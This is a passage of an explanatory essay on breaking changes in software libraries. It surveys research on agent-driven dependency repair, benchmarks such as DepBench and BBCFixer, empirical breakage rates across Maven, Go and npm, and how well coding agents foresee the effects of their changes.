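Maintainers can also answer some questions in advance, which is the purpose of OpenAI's scope of autonomy. They might allow an agent to publish documentation fixes without asking, but require approval for any release that rejects input the previous release accepted. The instruction should describe the effect on callers, since "ask before risky changes" leaves the agent to decide what is risky.

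For the few questions that remain, the team shouldn't rely on the agent to wait for an answer. The team can give the publishing credentials to a person or to a release system that requires a person's approval. An agent without those credentials can't publish Change B by mistake, even if it misjudges every number in the formula. If nobody answers, version 2.3.0 stays the latest release and the agent can move on to another task.

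## Fifth view: let dependents protect and repair themselves

If the maintainer approves Change B and publishes it as 3.0.0, nobody has to install it. A payroll company can stay on 2.3.0, try the new version on a copy of its own rate files, and upgrade when it has time. The company knows whether those files contain malformed lines, while an agent editing the library can only guess.

On the fifth view, dependents should protect themselves, and the agent should make the change and give it a version number that accurately reflects it. A careful dependent needs exact version pins and good tests anyway, because any release can break something by accident. Once it has them, extra caution by the provider adds little protection and delays improvements for everyone the change wouldn't have hurt.

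Some maintainers already work this way. In *Pure ESM package*, sindresorhus tells JavaScript developers that a package they use now works only with ESM, the language's newer module format. The notice explains how to switch and says those who can't yet do so can "stay on the existing version of the package".

### What maintainers owe their users

Almost every open-source licence disclaims any warranty. In *Open Source Maintainers Owe You Nothing*, a longtime maintainer of the package manager Homebrew concludes from this that maintainers have "zero obligations to any other maintainers, contributors or users". The post argues that maintainers burn out because they forget this and treat users as customers.

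Brett Cannon's *The social contract of open source* compares open-source code to USB drives left on a front lawn under a sign saying "FREE". Cannon, a Python developer, says maintainers "owe you quite literally nothing" and users should expect nothing from the next release. One example is a Python security project that started using Rust and received abuse from people whose old hardware it no longer supported.

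Another maintainer disagrees in *Unless Explicitly Specified Otherwise, Open Source Software With Users Carries Moral Obligations* (2023), arguing that the warranty clause determines what users can sue over but not what they can fairly expect. In this view, maintainers are free to do nothing, but if they publish a package with installation instructions, they have invited users and shouldn't be actively hostile to them. If they promise SemVer, they should try to follow it.

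All of these arguments allow publishing Change B as 3.0.0. They differ on whether a maintainer who promises SemVer may knowingly release it as 2.3.1. Only the third post clearly condemns this. The burnout argument is somewhat weaker when an agent does the work, because it is about saving volunteers' time. An agent can draft a migration note in seconds, although a person still has to read it and answer questions about it. Companies that sell access to a web API have contracts with their customers, so the licence argument doesn't help them much.

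### The argument from cheap repair

A newer argument is that preventing a break is worth less if a dependent's coding agent can repair it in minutes. Swift (2025), in *Coding agents and the plasticity of code*, describes code that now "bends rather than breaks", because the agent remembers which files need updating, runs the tests and fixes the knock-on errors. panthema (2026) similarly says that agents "will tirelessly apply mechanical changes across larger codebases".

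Both describe code the agent can see. Swift credits tests and types with showing the agent what it has broken, but a provider's agent gets no such signal from dependents it cannot see. panthema calls tracking external dependencies "the hardest problem" and recommends deprecation protocols with clear timelines. The argument therefore works only if each dependent has its own agent to make the repair.

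### How an automated repair works

A repair often begins with a bot such as Dependabot or Renovate, which opens a pull request that raises a dependency's version number. It then takes four steps:

1. Detect the failure by building the dependent and running its tests with the new version.
2. Find the upstream change responsible, from the error message, the release notes or the library's code.
3. Edit every place where the dependent relies on the old behaviour.
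4. Rerun the tests, and return to step 2 if any still fail.

Change A, which renamed `load_rates` to `read_rates`, is an easy case because the error names the missing function. *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a similar case. Version 2.0 of SnakeYAML, a Java library for reading configuration files, started requiring an extra argument to create a `Constructor`. The agent found the failing call in the compiler's output, looked up the class in the new documentation, and added the argument wherever it was missing.

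Many updates need no repair, so running an agent on every one wastes money. *When Should Dependency Updates Invoke Repair Agents?* (2026) found that easily computed signals, available as soon as an update is opened, help identify the updates that will need an agent.

### Two benchmarks called DepBench

Two 2026 papers introduced different benchmarks under the name DepBench, although three researchers worked on both. The 203-task version comes from Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*. The 95-task version comes from Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DepRepair*. Their results are far apart:

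| | Luo and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 203 updates that a bot opened and people had to finish, in five package ecosystems | 95 major upgrades of ten popular libraries, in four ecosystems |
| Could the agent run tests while working? | Yes | No |
| Best ordinary agent | 49.3% (Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5) | 87.4% (Codex with GPT-5.5) |
| Best result with the paper's own method | 56.7% (DepUpgrader) | 89.5% (DepRepair) |

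Luo and colleagues started from 4,660 pull requests and kept a task only if it passed four checks. The project had to work before the upgrade, fail the updated tests after it, and pass them once the developers' repair was added. It also had to fail with the repair but without the upgrade. Each agent then had an hour to upgrade and repair the project, without seeing the developers' repair or the updated tests.

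Ten combinations of four agent products and three models attempted the tasks, and 65 tasks were not solved by any of them. The product mattered a lot, since GPT-5.5 solved 100 tasks in Copilot CLI but only 70 in Claude Code.

The most common problem was an incomplete migration, which occurred in 36.5% of failed runs. In one task, a library for GitLab changed its ID numbers from `int` to `int64`. Two agents updated part of the project but left a helper function that converted them back to `int`.

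In another 31.5% of failed runs, the repaired code ran but gave the wrong result. One task upgraded Gremlin, a database query language, to a version that raises an error when a sum exceeds the largest long integer. Two agents added code to preserve the old result and failed because the updated test expected the error. Another project might want exactly that repair for its own users, so the agents' choice was not simply incompetent.

 

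DepBench's 95 tasks are easier to look up. They include well-known migrations, such as from version 4 to 5 of JUnit, a Java testing tool, and Yang and colleagues kept only tasks with usable release notes, changelogs or version comparisons. The models had probably also seen many such migrations in training. DepRepair solved every task that only moved imports, but at most 70% of those in which the library's design had changed. It solved two more tasks than Codex, which is too small a difference to show that it is better.

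The 203 tasks are a better guide to what dependents of an ordinary library face when an upgrade requires repairs. They leave out upgrades that needed no repair, so 49.3% isn't the success rate for upgrades in general. Current agents may also do better, since Luo and colleagues used the newer GPT-6 Astra only to settle disagreements about why runs had failed, not to attempt the tasks.

### When the failing test points the wrong way

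Behavioural breaks are harder to repair because the error often appears far from its cause. *Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot plugin that runs polls about where to get coffee. The plugin called `_.sample()`, from the JavaScript library lodash, to pick three random venues. After a lodash upgrade, the function ignored the requested number and returned a single venue, so the plugin stored an empty list. Six tests failed, and their error messages named only the test file. To repair the plugin, somebody had to discover that picking several items now required a new function, `_.sampleSize()`.

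Reading everything that changed in the library is rarely practical. Chen and colleagues collected 100 behavioural breaks, 41 in Python and 59 in JavaScript, and the median difference between the two library versions was 115,866 lines. Documentation often doesn't help either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of Java libraries in which only 27.7% of behavioural incompatibilities were documented.

Their tool, BBCFixer, runs the failing test with both versions of the library and, like the Java tool GILESI, looks for calls that return different values. It ranks calls from the dependent's own code first, especially those from files named in the error, and then prefers the earliest. It uses the top-ranked function to select the relevant parts of the library's changes, and gives the agent those parts along with the old and new return values.

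Chen and colleagues tested it with two low-priced models, three times on each break. They compared it with the same agent working alone and with BDUpdater, a method in which the agent first searches changelogs, release notes and commit messages for breaking changes.

| Average pass rate | qwen3-coder | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 49.7% | 60.0% |
| BDUpdater | 38.0% | 61.7% |
| BBCFixer | 58.0% | 67.3% |

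When the agent worked alone, it usually didn't look at the library's code or documentation. About two-thirds of its failures happened because it never identified the function that had changed. In the coffee example, it kept editing the function that picked the winner until it ran out of steps. With BBCFixer, it identified the cause within five steps.

The gains are useful but modest, and nobody has measured them with the strongest models. BBCFixer's evidence identified the right function in only 51 of the 100 cases. BBCFixer can miss a change that acts through a setting or an operator, such as NumPy 2's new rules for combining number types.

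Change C, which returns the rates alphabetically, should suit this method well. If an invoicing package's test fails because a total is wrong, the error may mention only the invoice, but comparing the two runs would show `load_rates` returning the same rates in a different order.

### Dependents that can't repair themselves

Clients of a live web API can't stay on the old version or test the new one first unless the provider offers both versions. A client that is itself an agent may cope better with changes than handwritten code does. API Evangelist, a site about managing APIs, accepts that an agent will adapt when a field called `qty` becomes `quantity`, but argues that agents handle changes in meaning worse than people do.

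Its main example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. A model chooses among these tools by reading their descriptions, so a provider that rewords a description can change which tool the model picks without causing an error. API Evangelist catalogued 61,097 MCP tools, of which 58,937 had a written description.

Abandoned packages have nobody to start a repair, even one that would cost a few cents. Maintained projects fall behind too. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 81.5% of systems kept outdated dependencies. Staying on an old version avoids the break for a while, but the project may miss security fixes, because few open-source maintainers have time to support two major versions. Waiting also makes the eventual upgrade larger. When one project in the study by Reyes and colleagues upgraded from SnakeYAML 1.17 to 2.0, it got 271 compilation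 errors.

Silent failures are the most serious gap, because a repair starts only when a check fails or somebody notices a problem. Luo and colleagues cite a September 2026 report from Spotify about an automated dependency upgrade that passed the company's checks but then failed in use and affected users. If the invoicing package has no test that depends on the order of the rates, a bot could merge Change C without calling a repair agent.

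### Who pays for the repairs

Even when every dependent can repair itself, the provider saves effort by burdening all of them. API Evangelist makes this point about agents that absorb API changes, where the provider avoids writing one deprecation notice but every client faces computing costs, delays, retries and wrong answers.

The results for BBCFixer allow a rough estimate of the work a break creates for dependents. With GLM-4.5-Air, each successful repair cost 5.4 cents, including the cost of failed attempts. If a break hit 1,000 dependents and the same rates held, agents would repair 673 of them for about $36. Suppose a person spends ten minutes reviewing each successful repair and an hour fixing each of the other 327 by hand. People would then spend about 439 hours in total, or 26 minutes per dependent. If the provider could have avoided the break with an hour's work, doing so would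 have saved time overall if the break hit at least three dependents.

The ten minutes and the hour are made-up figures, and Chen and colleagues deliberately left out breaks whose error message pointed straight to the repair. But the estimate shows why a low price per repair doesn't guarantee a low total cost. Most of the cost is people's time, which falls only if they can trust the repairs without checking them.

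Dependents could save some of this time by sharing repairs. Reyes and colleagues built BigBag, in which an agent writes a small program to make the necessary edits, so that other projects can run it too. They tested it on 157 Java updates that stopped a project from compiling, and the best setup repaired 66 (42%). The paper's headline rate of 78.6% counts only cases in which the agent produced a valid editing program that compiled.

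For 16 of those updates, they ran the program on other projects the same update had broken, and it repaired 43 of 129. In 72 of the 86 failures, it found nothing to edit because the agent had seen only how one project used the library. Programs did best when every project needed the same edit. For example, one that renamed `javax.validation` to `jakarta.validation` throughout repaired 16 of 20 projects.

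The provider's agent is better placed to write such a program because it has access to every change it made. For Change A, it could publish a short script that replaces `load_rates` with `read_rates`. Keeping the old name as an alias would still be less work for everyone.

### What a repair agent needs from the provider

Dependents can repair themselves more easily if the provider explains the change well, but a long changelog can make matters worse. Yang and colleagues gave models different amounts of information about the same 95 upgrades:

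| | No upstream information | Raw changelog or migration guide | DepRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one reply | 82.1% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 73.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6, one reply | 71.6% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 81.1% | 57.9% | Not tested |

DepRepair first turns the upstream documents into short rules, each giving the old name, the new name and the edit required. It then lists where the dependent uses the old names and adds advice for that type of change. Together, these steps raised the pass rate by 7.4 points with GPT-5.5 and 10.5 with Opus 4.6. Without the advice, Opus 4.6 solved only 61.1% of the tasks, fewer than it solved with no upstream information. The models couldn't run tests in this experiment, so they had no way to discover that they had misread a changelog.

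In the 203-task benchmark, where agents could run tests, DepUpgrader also helped, raising the pass rate from 49.3% to 56.7% with Copilot CLI and from 48.8% to 51.7% with Codex. DepUpgrader is a set of written instructions to read the migration documents for the right version, find every affected use and check for leftovers. Because the instructions changed several things at once, these figures don't show how much the documents contributed.

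Where the provider puts the explanation may matter as much as how it is written. Without DepUpgrader, Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 consulted documentation in only 18 of 203 runs, but inspected the dependency's installed code or interface in 151. A repair agent is therefore more likely to see a note beside the changed function in the installed package than a page on the project's website.

For a behavioural break, the note should include the old and new results, which the provider's agent already has if it ran a differential test. For Change C, it could be this short:

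```text
load_rates: the order of the result changed in 2.3.1

2.3.0 returned  [('USD', 1.0), ('EUR', 0.92)]
2.3.1 returns   [('EUR', 0.92), ('USD', 1.0)]

Affected: code that relies on position, such as load_rates(path)[0]
Edit: name the base currency instead of taking the first entry
```

A dependent's agent that reads this can search for code that relies on position, even if every test passes.

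## How often a breaking change reaches anyone

A changelog note about Change C, the parser that returns exchange rates alphabetically, helps only dependents that rely on the old order. If none do, the note wastes a minute of each reader's time. Much of the disagreement between the five views is about how often breaking changes harm dependents. If harm is rare, most warnings about interface changes are noise, and it is reasonable to let the few affected dependents make their own repairs. But if breaking changes often cause harm, an agent that stays silent leaves strangers with real problems to fix.

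In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Semantic Versioning in Golang Ecosystem*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) counted 363,428 breaking changes in Go packages and found that only 3.1% affected code used by the client programs they examined. If a tool had warned those clients about every break, about 97% of its warnings would have been irrelevant. Yet that 3.1% affected up to a third of the clients, because many programs use the same popular parts of a library.

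### How often releases break SemVer

The largest Java study, *Breaking Bad?* (Ochoa, Degueule and colleagues, 2021), is a replication. It compared 119,879 pairs of adjacent library releases from Maven, dating from 2005 to 2018. It included only releases used by at least one outside project, which made up just 12% of the releases in the registry.

Of the 98,591 minor and patch upgrades, which should be compatible under SemVer, 20.1% contained a breaking change. The rate was 37.9% for minor releases and 14.6% for patches. The study's overall SemVer compliance rate, 83.4%, is higher because it also counts major and 0.x releases, which are allowed to contain breaking changes.

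Li and colleagues report that 86.3% of 124,532 Go upgrades complied with semantic versioning, but about half of those upgrades were 0.x releases, in which semantic versioning allows breaking changes. Of the minor and patch upgrades, 28.6% contained a breaking change.

The share of minor and patch releases with a breaking change has fallen in both ecosystems. In Maven it fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018, and in Go from 36.3% in September 2018 to 7.8% in March 2023. The overall averages therefore overstate how often recent releases contain a breaking change. Both datasets end before coding agents wrote much library code.

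These rates depend heavily on method. Ochoa and colleagues replicated a study that had found breaking changes in 35.9% of major releases and 35.7% of minor ones, which suggested that version numbers didn't indicate whether a release contained breaking changes. When they reanalysed its data with stricter filters and a more accurate detector, they found breaking changes in 72.7% of major releases and 50.1% of minor ones.

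### How many clients would break

A release can violate SemVer without hurting anyone, so researchers also looked at client code.

Ochoa and colleagues checked whether each of 15,701 randomly sampled clients would break if it moved to the next release of a library it used. They found that 1,237 (7.9%) would. The rate was 5.0% for patch releases, 7.8% for minor ones, 11.7% for major ones and 16.8% for 0.x releases. They used their tool, Maracas, to search compiled code for uses of anything that changed, and didn't compile or run the clients. On 345 small test programs, Maracas found 98.5% of the real errors, and 96.3% of its reports were correct.

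Li and colleagues used a similar method and found that 50,485 of 151,589 Go clients (33.3%) might be affected. It is safer to treat this figure as an upper limit. Of these clients, 37.2% used a constant whose value had changed, which often does no harm. Another 45.4% used an interface that had gained a method. Adding a method breaks only programs that supply their own version of the interface, but the matching rule, as the paper describes it, flags any program that refers to the interface.

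Two other Java studies upgraded dependencies in real projects. In *An extended study of syntactic breaking changes in the wild*, Jayasuriya, Ou and colleagues (2025) started with 18,415 Maven packages from GitHub that compiled successfully. They updated outdated dependencies to the latest stable version, usually one at a time, and recompiled. Of 70,840 updates, 8,207 (11.58%) produced compilation errors. Excluding near-duplicates, where several parts of one library had to be updated together, the figure was 9.31%.

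The 11.58% figure is a share of updates, although it appears in the paper's list of findings as a share of clients. So a project with ten outdated dependencies counts ten times.

Some clients called library code in packages labelled "internal". Updating those dependencies caused compilation errors in 192 of 932 cases (20.6%). SemVer doesn't cover internal code, so the maintainers were free to change it. Such cases were rare, at 0.65% of all dependencies, but an agent shouldn't assume that nobody outside the library uses code labelled "internal".

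Compilation can't reveal a behavioural break. Jayasuriya, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of APIs Behavioral Breaking Changes on Client Applications*, ran clients' tests after dependency updates and found that 2.30% of the updates had behavioural breaks that affected those tests. The true rate must be higher, because tests miss many breaks. Chen and colleagues cite a Java study in which projects' tests caught 47% of the faults that researchers had planted in direct dependencies and 35% of those in transitive ones. If real breaks are about as hard to catch as planted ones, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

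### Breaks that actually appeared in npm

In *I depended on you and you broke me* (2021), Venturini, Cogo and colleagues looked for manifesting breaks in a random sample of 384 npm packages that had tests. They rebuilt 3,230 past releases in which a dependency had changed, and ran the tests. When a build or test failed, they read the logs and the code to find out which package had caused the failure.

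Dependencies caused 450 of the 1,276 failures, so 13.9% of the releases tested failed for that reason. Another 261 failures had outside causes, such as a web service that no longer existed. An automated count would have attributed many of those to the libraries. Of the 384 packages, 45 (11.7%) had at least one manifesting break.

The 450 failures came from 55 different breaks, or 64 cases if a break that hit several packages counts once for each of them. Minor releases introduced 28 of those cases and patch releases another 28, or 87.5% together. The abstract's "44% were introduced both in minor and patch releases" therefore means 44% each. Venturini and colleagues set out to study minor and patch updates, so these figures can't show how major releases compare.

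The abstract also says that clients recovered by themselves in half of the cases, but the paper's own breakdown gives that half to the providers:

| Who resolved the break | Cases | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| The provider that caused it | 32 (50%) | 7 days |
| A package between the provider and the client | 12 (18.8%) | 4 days |
| The client | 13 (20.3%) | 134 days |
| Nobody | 7 (10.9%) | – |

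Clients recovered by themselves in only 39.1% of cases, even when the packages in between are counted as clients. This low rate is some evidence against the fifth view, which relies on dependents to repair themselves, although the study predates repair agents. The rate also shows the value of a provider that responds quickly to complaints.

### Why the figures can't be ranked

Put side by side, the studies seem to show that Go clients are about four times as likely to break as Maven clients:

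| Study | Result | Share of what | What counted as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochoa and colleagues, Maven | 7.9% | Clients moving to the next release, of any kind | Code that uses a changed element in a breaking way |
| Li and colleagues, Go | 33.3% | Clients of minor and patch releases known to contain a break | Code that refers to a changed element |
| Jayasuriya and colleagues, compiling Java clients | 11.58% | Updates to the latest version | A compilation error |
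| Jayasuriya and colleagues, testing Java clients | 2.30% | Dependency updates | A test affected by changed behaviour |
| Venturini and colleagues, npm | 11.7% | Packages, over their whole release history | A failed build or test, traced to a dependency by hand |

Most of the gap between Maven and Go comes from how each study chose its sample (third column). For Go, Li and colleagues left out every client whose library had released a compatible update, while for Maven, Ochoa and colleagues describe a sample drawn from all upgrades. As a rough correction, if 28.6% of minor and patch releases in Go contain a breaking change, and 33.3% of the clients of those releases are affected, then an average release affects about 9.5% of clients (0.286 × 0.333), assuming breaking releases have about as many clients as other releases. This is close to Maven's 7.8% for minor releases, and the Go method probably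 overcounts.

The breakage rate also depends on how many versions an upgrade spans. When Jayasuriya and colleagues moved Java clients only to the next version instead of the latest, the rate of compilation errors fell from 11.58% to 4.35%. The npm figure covers years of releases, so it would be higher if the same packages had longer histories.

Two methods applied to the same clients can identify different ones as broken. Jayasuriya and colleagues also ran japicmp, the comparison tool Maracas is built on, and checked its reports against the library functions each client used. This flagged a source break at the version where the failure began in only 18.5% of the updates that failed to compile, partly because they checked only direct dependencies. So similar percentages from two studies don't show that both found the same problem.

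### From a rate to a number of dependents

To estimate how many dependents a release will break, multiply three numbers:

expected broken dependents = *N* × *u* × *p*

Here *N* is the number of dependents, *u* is the share that install the release, and *p* is the chance that one of those breaks. Suppose an agent is about to publish a patch release of a Java library and knows nothing about the release's contents. Ochoa and colleagues' rate for patches gives *p* = 5.0%. For *u*, Chen and colleagues cite a study of Apache projects in which clients ignored 69% of new releases, which suggests *u* = 31%.

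| Library release | *N* | Broken if everyone upgrades | Broken if 31% upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median in the Maven study | 2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Mean in the Maven study | 25 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| commons-io 2.4, the most used | 36,186 | about 1,800 | about 560 |

The Maven counts treat each version of a client as a separate client, so they overstate the number of separate projects. Even so, the same 5% amounts to almost no failures for a typical library and hundreds for a popular one. An agent policy that ignores *N* will be wrong for one of them.

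The damage is also less evenly spread across releases than the averages suggest. Only 14.6% of patch releases contain a breaking change, and those releases cause all the interface damage. If those releases have as many clients as others, the library with 25 dependents, which averages 1.3 broken dependents per patch, would break none for about six releases and then about eight or nine in the seventh.

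An agent that wrote the change can usually estimate *p* more accurately than the average rate does. If it has renamed `load_rates`, as in Change A, the change will break almost every dependent that calls the function and no others, so the share of dependents that call it is a much better estimate than 5%. The published rates are most useful before anyone has read the diff, such as when a team is deciding how much checking to require for routine releases.

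### Exposure and actual breakage

The 2026 review by Chen and colleagues is the best guide to the wider research, although its main findings on impact often rest on one or two studies. They searched the full text of three academic databases in April 2026 and found 2,750 different papers. A language model helped with the first screening, but the first author checked every title and abstract. Screening left 50 papers, and following citations in both directions added 47 more. They excluded blog posts, company reports and papers that treated breaking changes as a side issue, so the review contains little about how companies handle breaks internally.

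The review found that breaking changes could affect far more clients than they actually break. In the Pharo ecosystem, API changes potentially affected 61% of client systems, but only 5% reacted to them. In a Java study, the median share of clients affected was 2.54%.

The gap has two explanations, with opposite implications for an agent. Many clients never use the part that changed, so the break is harmless to them and a warning is unnecessary. Others use it but don't upgrade, so the break will affect them if they do. Jayasuriya and colleagues found that 71.6% of the dependencies in their sample were out of date, and their higher failure rate for longer upgrades suggests that at least some of the damage is only postponed. The Pharo figure is particularly hard to interpret because a system that didn't react may have been broken and abandoned.

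#### Popular methods get no special protection

On average, other libraries never call 87% of a Maven library's public methods. According to the review, maintainers break popular methods at about the same rate as unpopular ones. One likely explanation is that they often don't know which of their methods are popular.

A method's popularity is therefore much more useful for predicting how many people will notice a breaking change than whether somebody will make one. An agent also can't treat a maintainer's request to remove a function as evidence that nobody uses it. With a quick search of public code, the agent may learn more about the function's users than the maintainer knows.

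#### Breaks that arrive through another package

In npm, 57.8% of the 64 manifesting breaks came from transitive dependencies. In the Java study, changes in transitive dependencies caused 20.36% of a sample of compilation errors, more than any other single cause. These figures support the review's claim that most manifesting breaks come from transitive dependencies for npm, but not for Maven.

The npm share is probably too high as well. Venturini and colleagues restored each direct dependency to the version a package would have used at the time, but they deleted the lockfile, so npm could install much newer versions of indirect dependencies. Some of the resulting failures may never have happened when the release was new.

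Still, the cases show that a small change can break even indirect dependents. Version 4.3.0 of terser, a JavaScript tool, began wrapping certain functions in parentheses by default. This broke the tests of assetgraph-builder, which used terser only through another package. Like Change B, which made strict parsing the default, the terser change introduced a new default in a release that SemVer treats as compatible.

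In another case, the `ember-cli-qunit` package changed one function's return type. This caused no trouble for nearly three years, until a different package started checking the type more strictly. An agent that tested every dependent on the day of the change would have found nothing wrong.

Jayasuriya and colleagues found that 61.24% of the Java clients they studied used code from a transitive dependency without declaring it. An agent that updates one of a library's own dependencies can therefore break the library's clients without editing any public function. Comparing only the library's own interface before and after the change won't reveal this, so the agent should also list changed dependencies in its notice.

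### What is known about web APIs

Researchers have counted changes to web APIs but not the clients those changes broke. Of the 3,075 APIs in a study that Chen and colleagues cite, 714 had changed the type of a response field, and 409 had removed a response field that the old description guaranteed. Either change can break a client that reads the field.

A removal may also be harmless. DHIS2, a health-information system, removed five endpoints between two versions because they were unused or had been replaced.

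The package studies may understate the risk for web services. Fewer package clients break than are exposed to a breaking change, partly because clients stay on old versions. Most web clients can't do that, although a web provider can undo a bad change much faster. Measuring the damage would require data from clients as well as the provider's logs.

### What the studies miss

All the studies drew their clients from public registries or public repositories. Li and colleagues required more than five GitHub stars, and Jayasuriya and colleagues required at least five stars and a project that already compiled. Private applications may be better or much worse tested than these clients. In Maven, 56% of everything published had no client in the registry, so the study missed any users it had elsewhere.

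Silent failures are the largest gap in the evidence for an agent that changes behaviour. None of the studies based on interfaces or compilation could detect Change C. The test-based studies could detect it only if a client's test checked the order of the rates, and about half of the npm packages with dependencies had no real test script. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 35% of clients of the machine-learning library Scikit-Learn, and 21% of clients of the data-analysis library Pandas, were vulnerable to changed defaults. These percentages measure exposure, and finding out how many clients got different answers would require comparing their results before and after the change.

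Clients that never upgrade cause some studies to overcount the harm from breaking changes and others to undercount it. Studies that install the newest version for these clients count breaks they might never have encountered. Studies based on complaints or repairs count them as unharmed, even if their maintainers stay on a version with a security hole because they fear a break.

### Measuring agent-written changes

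None of these studies separates agents' changes from people's. A break rate in agents' pull requests shows how often agents make breaking changes, but not how many dependents then fail.

A better study would take merged agent changes to public libraries and match each with a human change of similar size and purpose, preferably in the same library. For each change, researchers would build the library just before and just after it. They would compile a random sample of dependents against both builds, run the dependents' tests and record what the library returned, so that a reordered list would show up even when every test passed. People would then check a sample of the differences to see which did harm.

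The main results would be the share of changes that break at least one dependent and the average number of dependents broken per change. The study would need about 430 changes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in that share from 5% to 10%. Companies could run the same comparison on their private code and publish only the counts. Following the dependents for a year would show how many installed the change.

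The researchers should also save what each agent said about compatibility before anyone tested the dependents. They could then work out how many of its warnings matched a real failure, and how many failures came without a warning.

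## How well agents foresee what a change will break

An agent can warn accurately about failures only if it has some idea of how its change affects other people's code. That takes several abilities. Suppose a maintainer asks for clearer names in the rates library. An agent that adds `read_rates` and keeps `load_rates` has avoided a break, perhaps without thinking about callers at all. If it instead renames the function and correctly lists the code that will stop working, it has predicted a break. If it realises that the company's dashboard, which is in another repository, also needs an edit, it has recognised work outside its own repository.

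An agent can be good at one of these and poor at the others, so a score for one says little about the rest.

### Avoiding breaks

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,191 pull requests by agents with 1,402 by people, all from Python projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. The agents were Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. The data end in August 2025.

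They dropped tasks such as documentation, which rarely affect a program's structure, leaving 4,798 agent and 1,026 human pull requests. They split these into patches, each covering the changes to one file in one commit. Their tool rebuilt the code before and after each patch and looked for 17 kinds of interface break, such as a removed function or a changed parameter.

It found a potential break in 3.45% of the agents' patches and 7.40% of the human ones. Counted by pull request, the rates were 11.3% and 21.18%. The type of task made a large difference:

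| Task | Agents' patches with a potential break | Human patches with a potential break |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chore (routine maintenance) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Ferdous and colleagues conclude that agents are safer at writing new code than at maintaining old code. They count performance work as new code, but agents did worse there too. The refactoring result is the most worrying for dependents. Refactoring is supposed to reorganise code without changing what it does for its users, so the maintainer is less likely to have wanted a break.

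The chore result may be based on few pull requests. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) counts 896 chores among 33,549 agent pull requests in all languages. If chores are as common in Python projects, the 9.35% comes from about 190 chore pull requests, and a few large ones could account for much of it.

The overall comparison is also weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because the human pull requests were far bigger. They averaged about 36 patches each, while agents' averaged about five. If the pull-request percentages apply to everything that passed the filter, each breaking human pull request contained about 13 breaking patches, and each breaking agent pull request about 1.5. A few large human reorganisations may therefore account for much of the 7.40%. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025), an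 earlier analysis of the same agents, found that their pull requests changed the structural complexity of code less often than people's did. Agents that seldom restructure code have fewer chances to break an interface. People also choose which jobs to give agents, which may affect the comparison.

Because the tool reads only patches, it can't tell whether a function has any users. It counts removing `load_rates` the same as removing a helper that somebody added last week and never released. Ferdous and colleagues acknowledge that some flagged functions may have no downstream users, and that the tool may flag functions nested inside other functions, which outside code can't call. They also didn't require pull requests to be merged, so some of these breaks never reached a project's main code. Li, Zhang and Hassan found that projects accept agents' pull requests less often than people's.

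To check the tool, two of the researchers each read 94 flagged patches; one confirmed 90 and the other 88. They didn't check a sample of unflagged patches, so nobody knows how many interface breaks the tool missed. The tool also can't detect behavioural breaks such as Change C.

### Whose confidence?

The third finding of the same study, which Ferdous and colleagues call a "Confidence Trap", is that an agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether its code is safe. Almost every agent pull request in the data has a confidence score of 8, 9 or 10. Potential breaks appeared in 3.94% of patches scored 8, 3.96% of those scored 9 and 3.16% of those scored 10.

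This conclusion holds only if the agent itself reported the score, and it probably didn't. The data come from the AIDev dataset, for which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected pull requests, comments, reviews and commits from GitHub. None of the tables they list in *AIDev* holds a score that agents reported. One table does hold labels from a GPT model, which read each pull request and classified its purpose, such as a bug fix or a chore.

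The paper doesn't define the dataset's confidence column, but the score most likely records the labelling model's confidence in the task type it assigned. That would explain why pull requests from five products are all scored on one scale, and why nearly all the scores are high, since most pull requests have an obvious purpose. The dataset also has a table of task types for the human pull requests. If that table has a confidence column too, the score can't be an agent's rating of its own code.

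If the inference is right, the finding shows only that pull requests with an obvious purpose contain slightly fewer breaks. It doesn't show whether agents know when their changes are risky.

### Predicting which code a change affects

Researchers usually test prediction inside one repository. They take a real commit and identify the edit that started it, known as the *seed change*. A model then has to list the other code that must change as a result.

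The model's list of functions is scored with three measures. Suppose `load_rates` starts returning a dictionary instead of a list, and six functions elsewhere in the library need edits as a result. The model names four functions, and three of them are correct.

- *Precision* is the share of the model's answers that are right: 3 ÷ 4 = 75%.
- *Recall* is the share of the affected code that the model found: 3 ÷ 6 = 50%.
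- *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall): 2 × 0.75 × 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 60%.

F1 is zero if the model gets nothing right. It weights precision and recall equally, which doesn't quite suit warnings to dependents, because a maintainer can dismiss one false warning in a minute but can't act on a warning they never received.

GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did very poorly in an early study. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (Stengg, Macho and Pinzger, 2025) tested them on 40 commits from open-source Java projects. In one commit, the developers changed a counter from a plain integer to a type that several threads can safely share, so a constructor had to create the new object. The models received the name of the seed change and a link to the old code on GitHub.

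The median F1 was zero for both models, so each model named no affected items correctly in at least half of the commits. Showing them the text of the seed change left the medians at zero but raised GPT-5's 75th-percentile F1 from 0.22 to 0.40.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a coding agent would do with the repository on its disk, where it can search the whole project for callers in seconds. The models could reach the code only through web search, and in the second experiment GPT-5-mini opened no source folder for 22 of the 40 commits. An answer also counted only if it gave the exact full name of the affected item.

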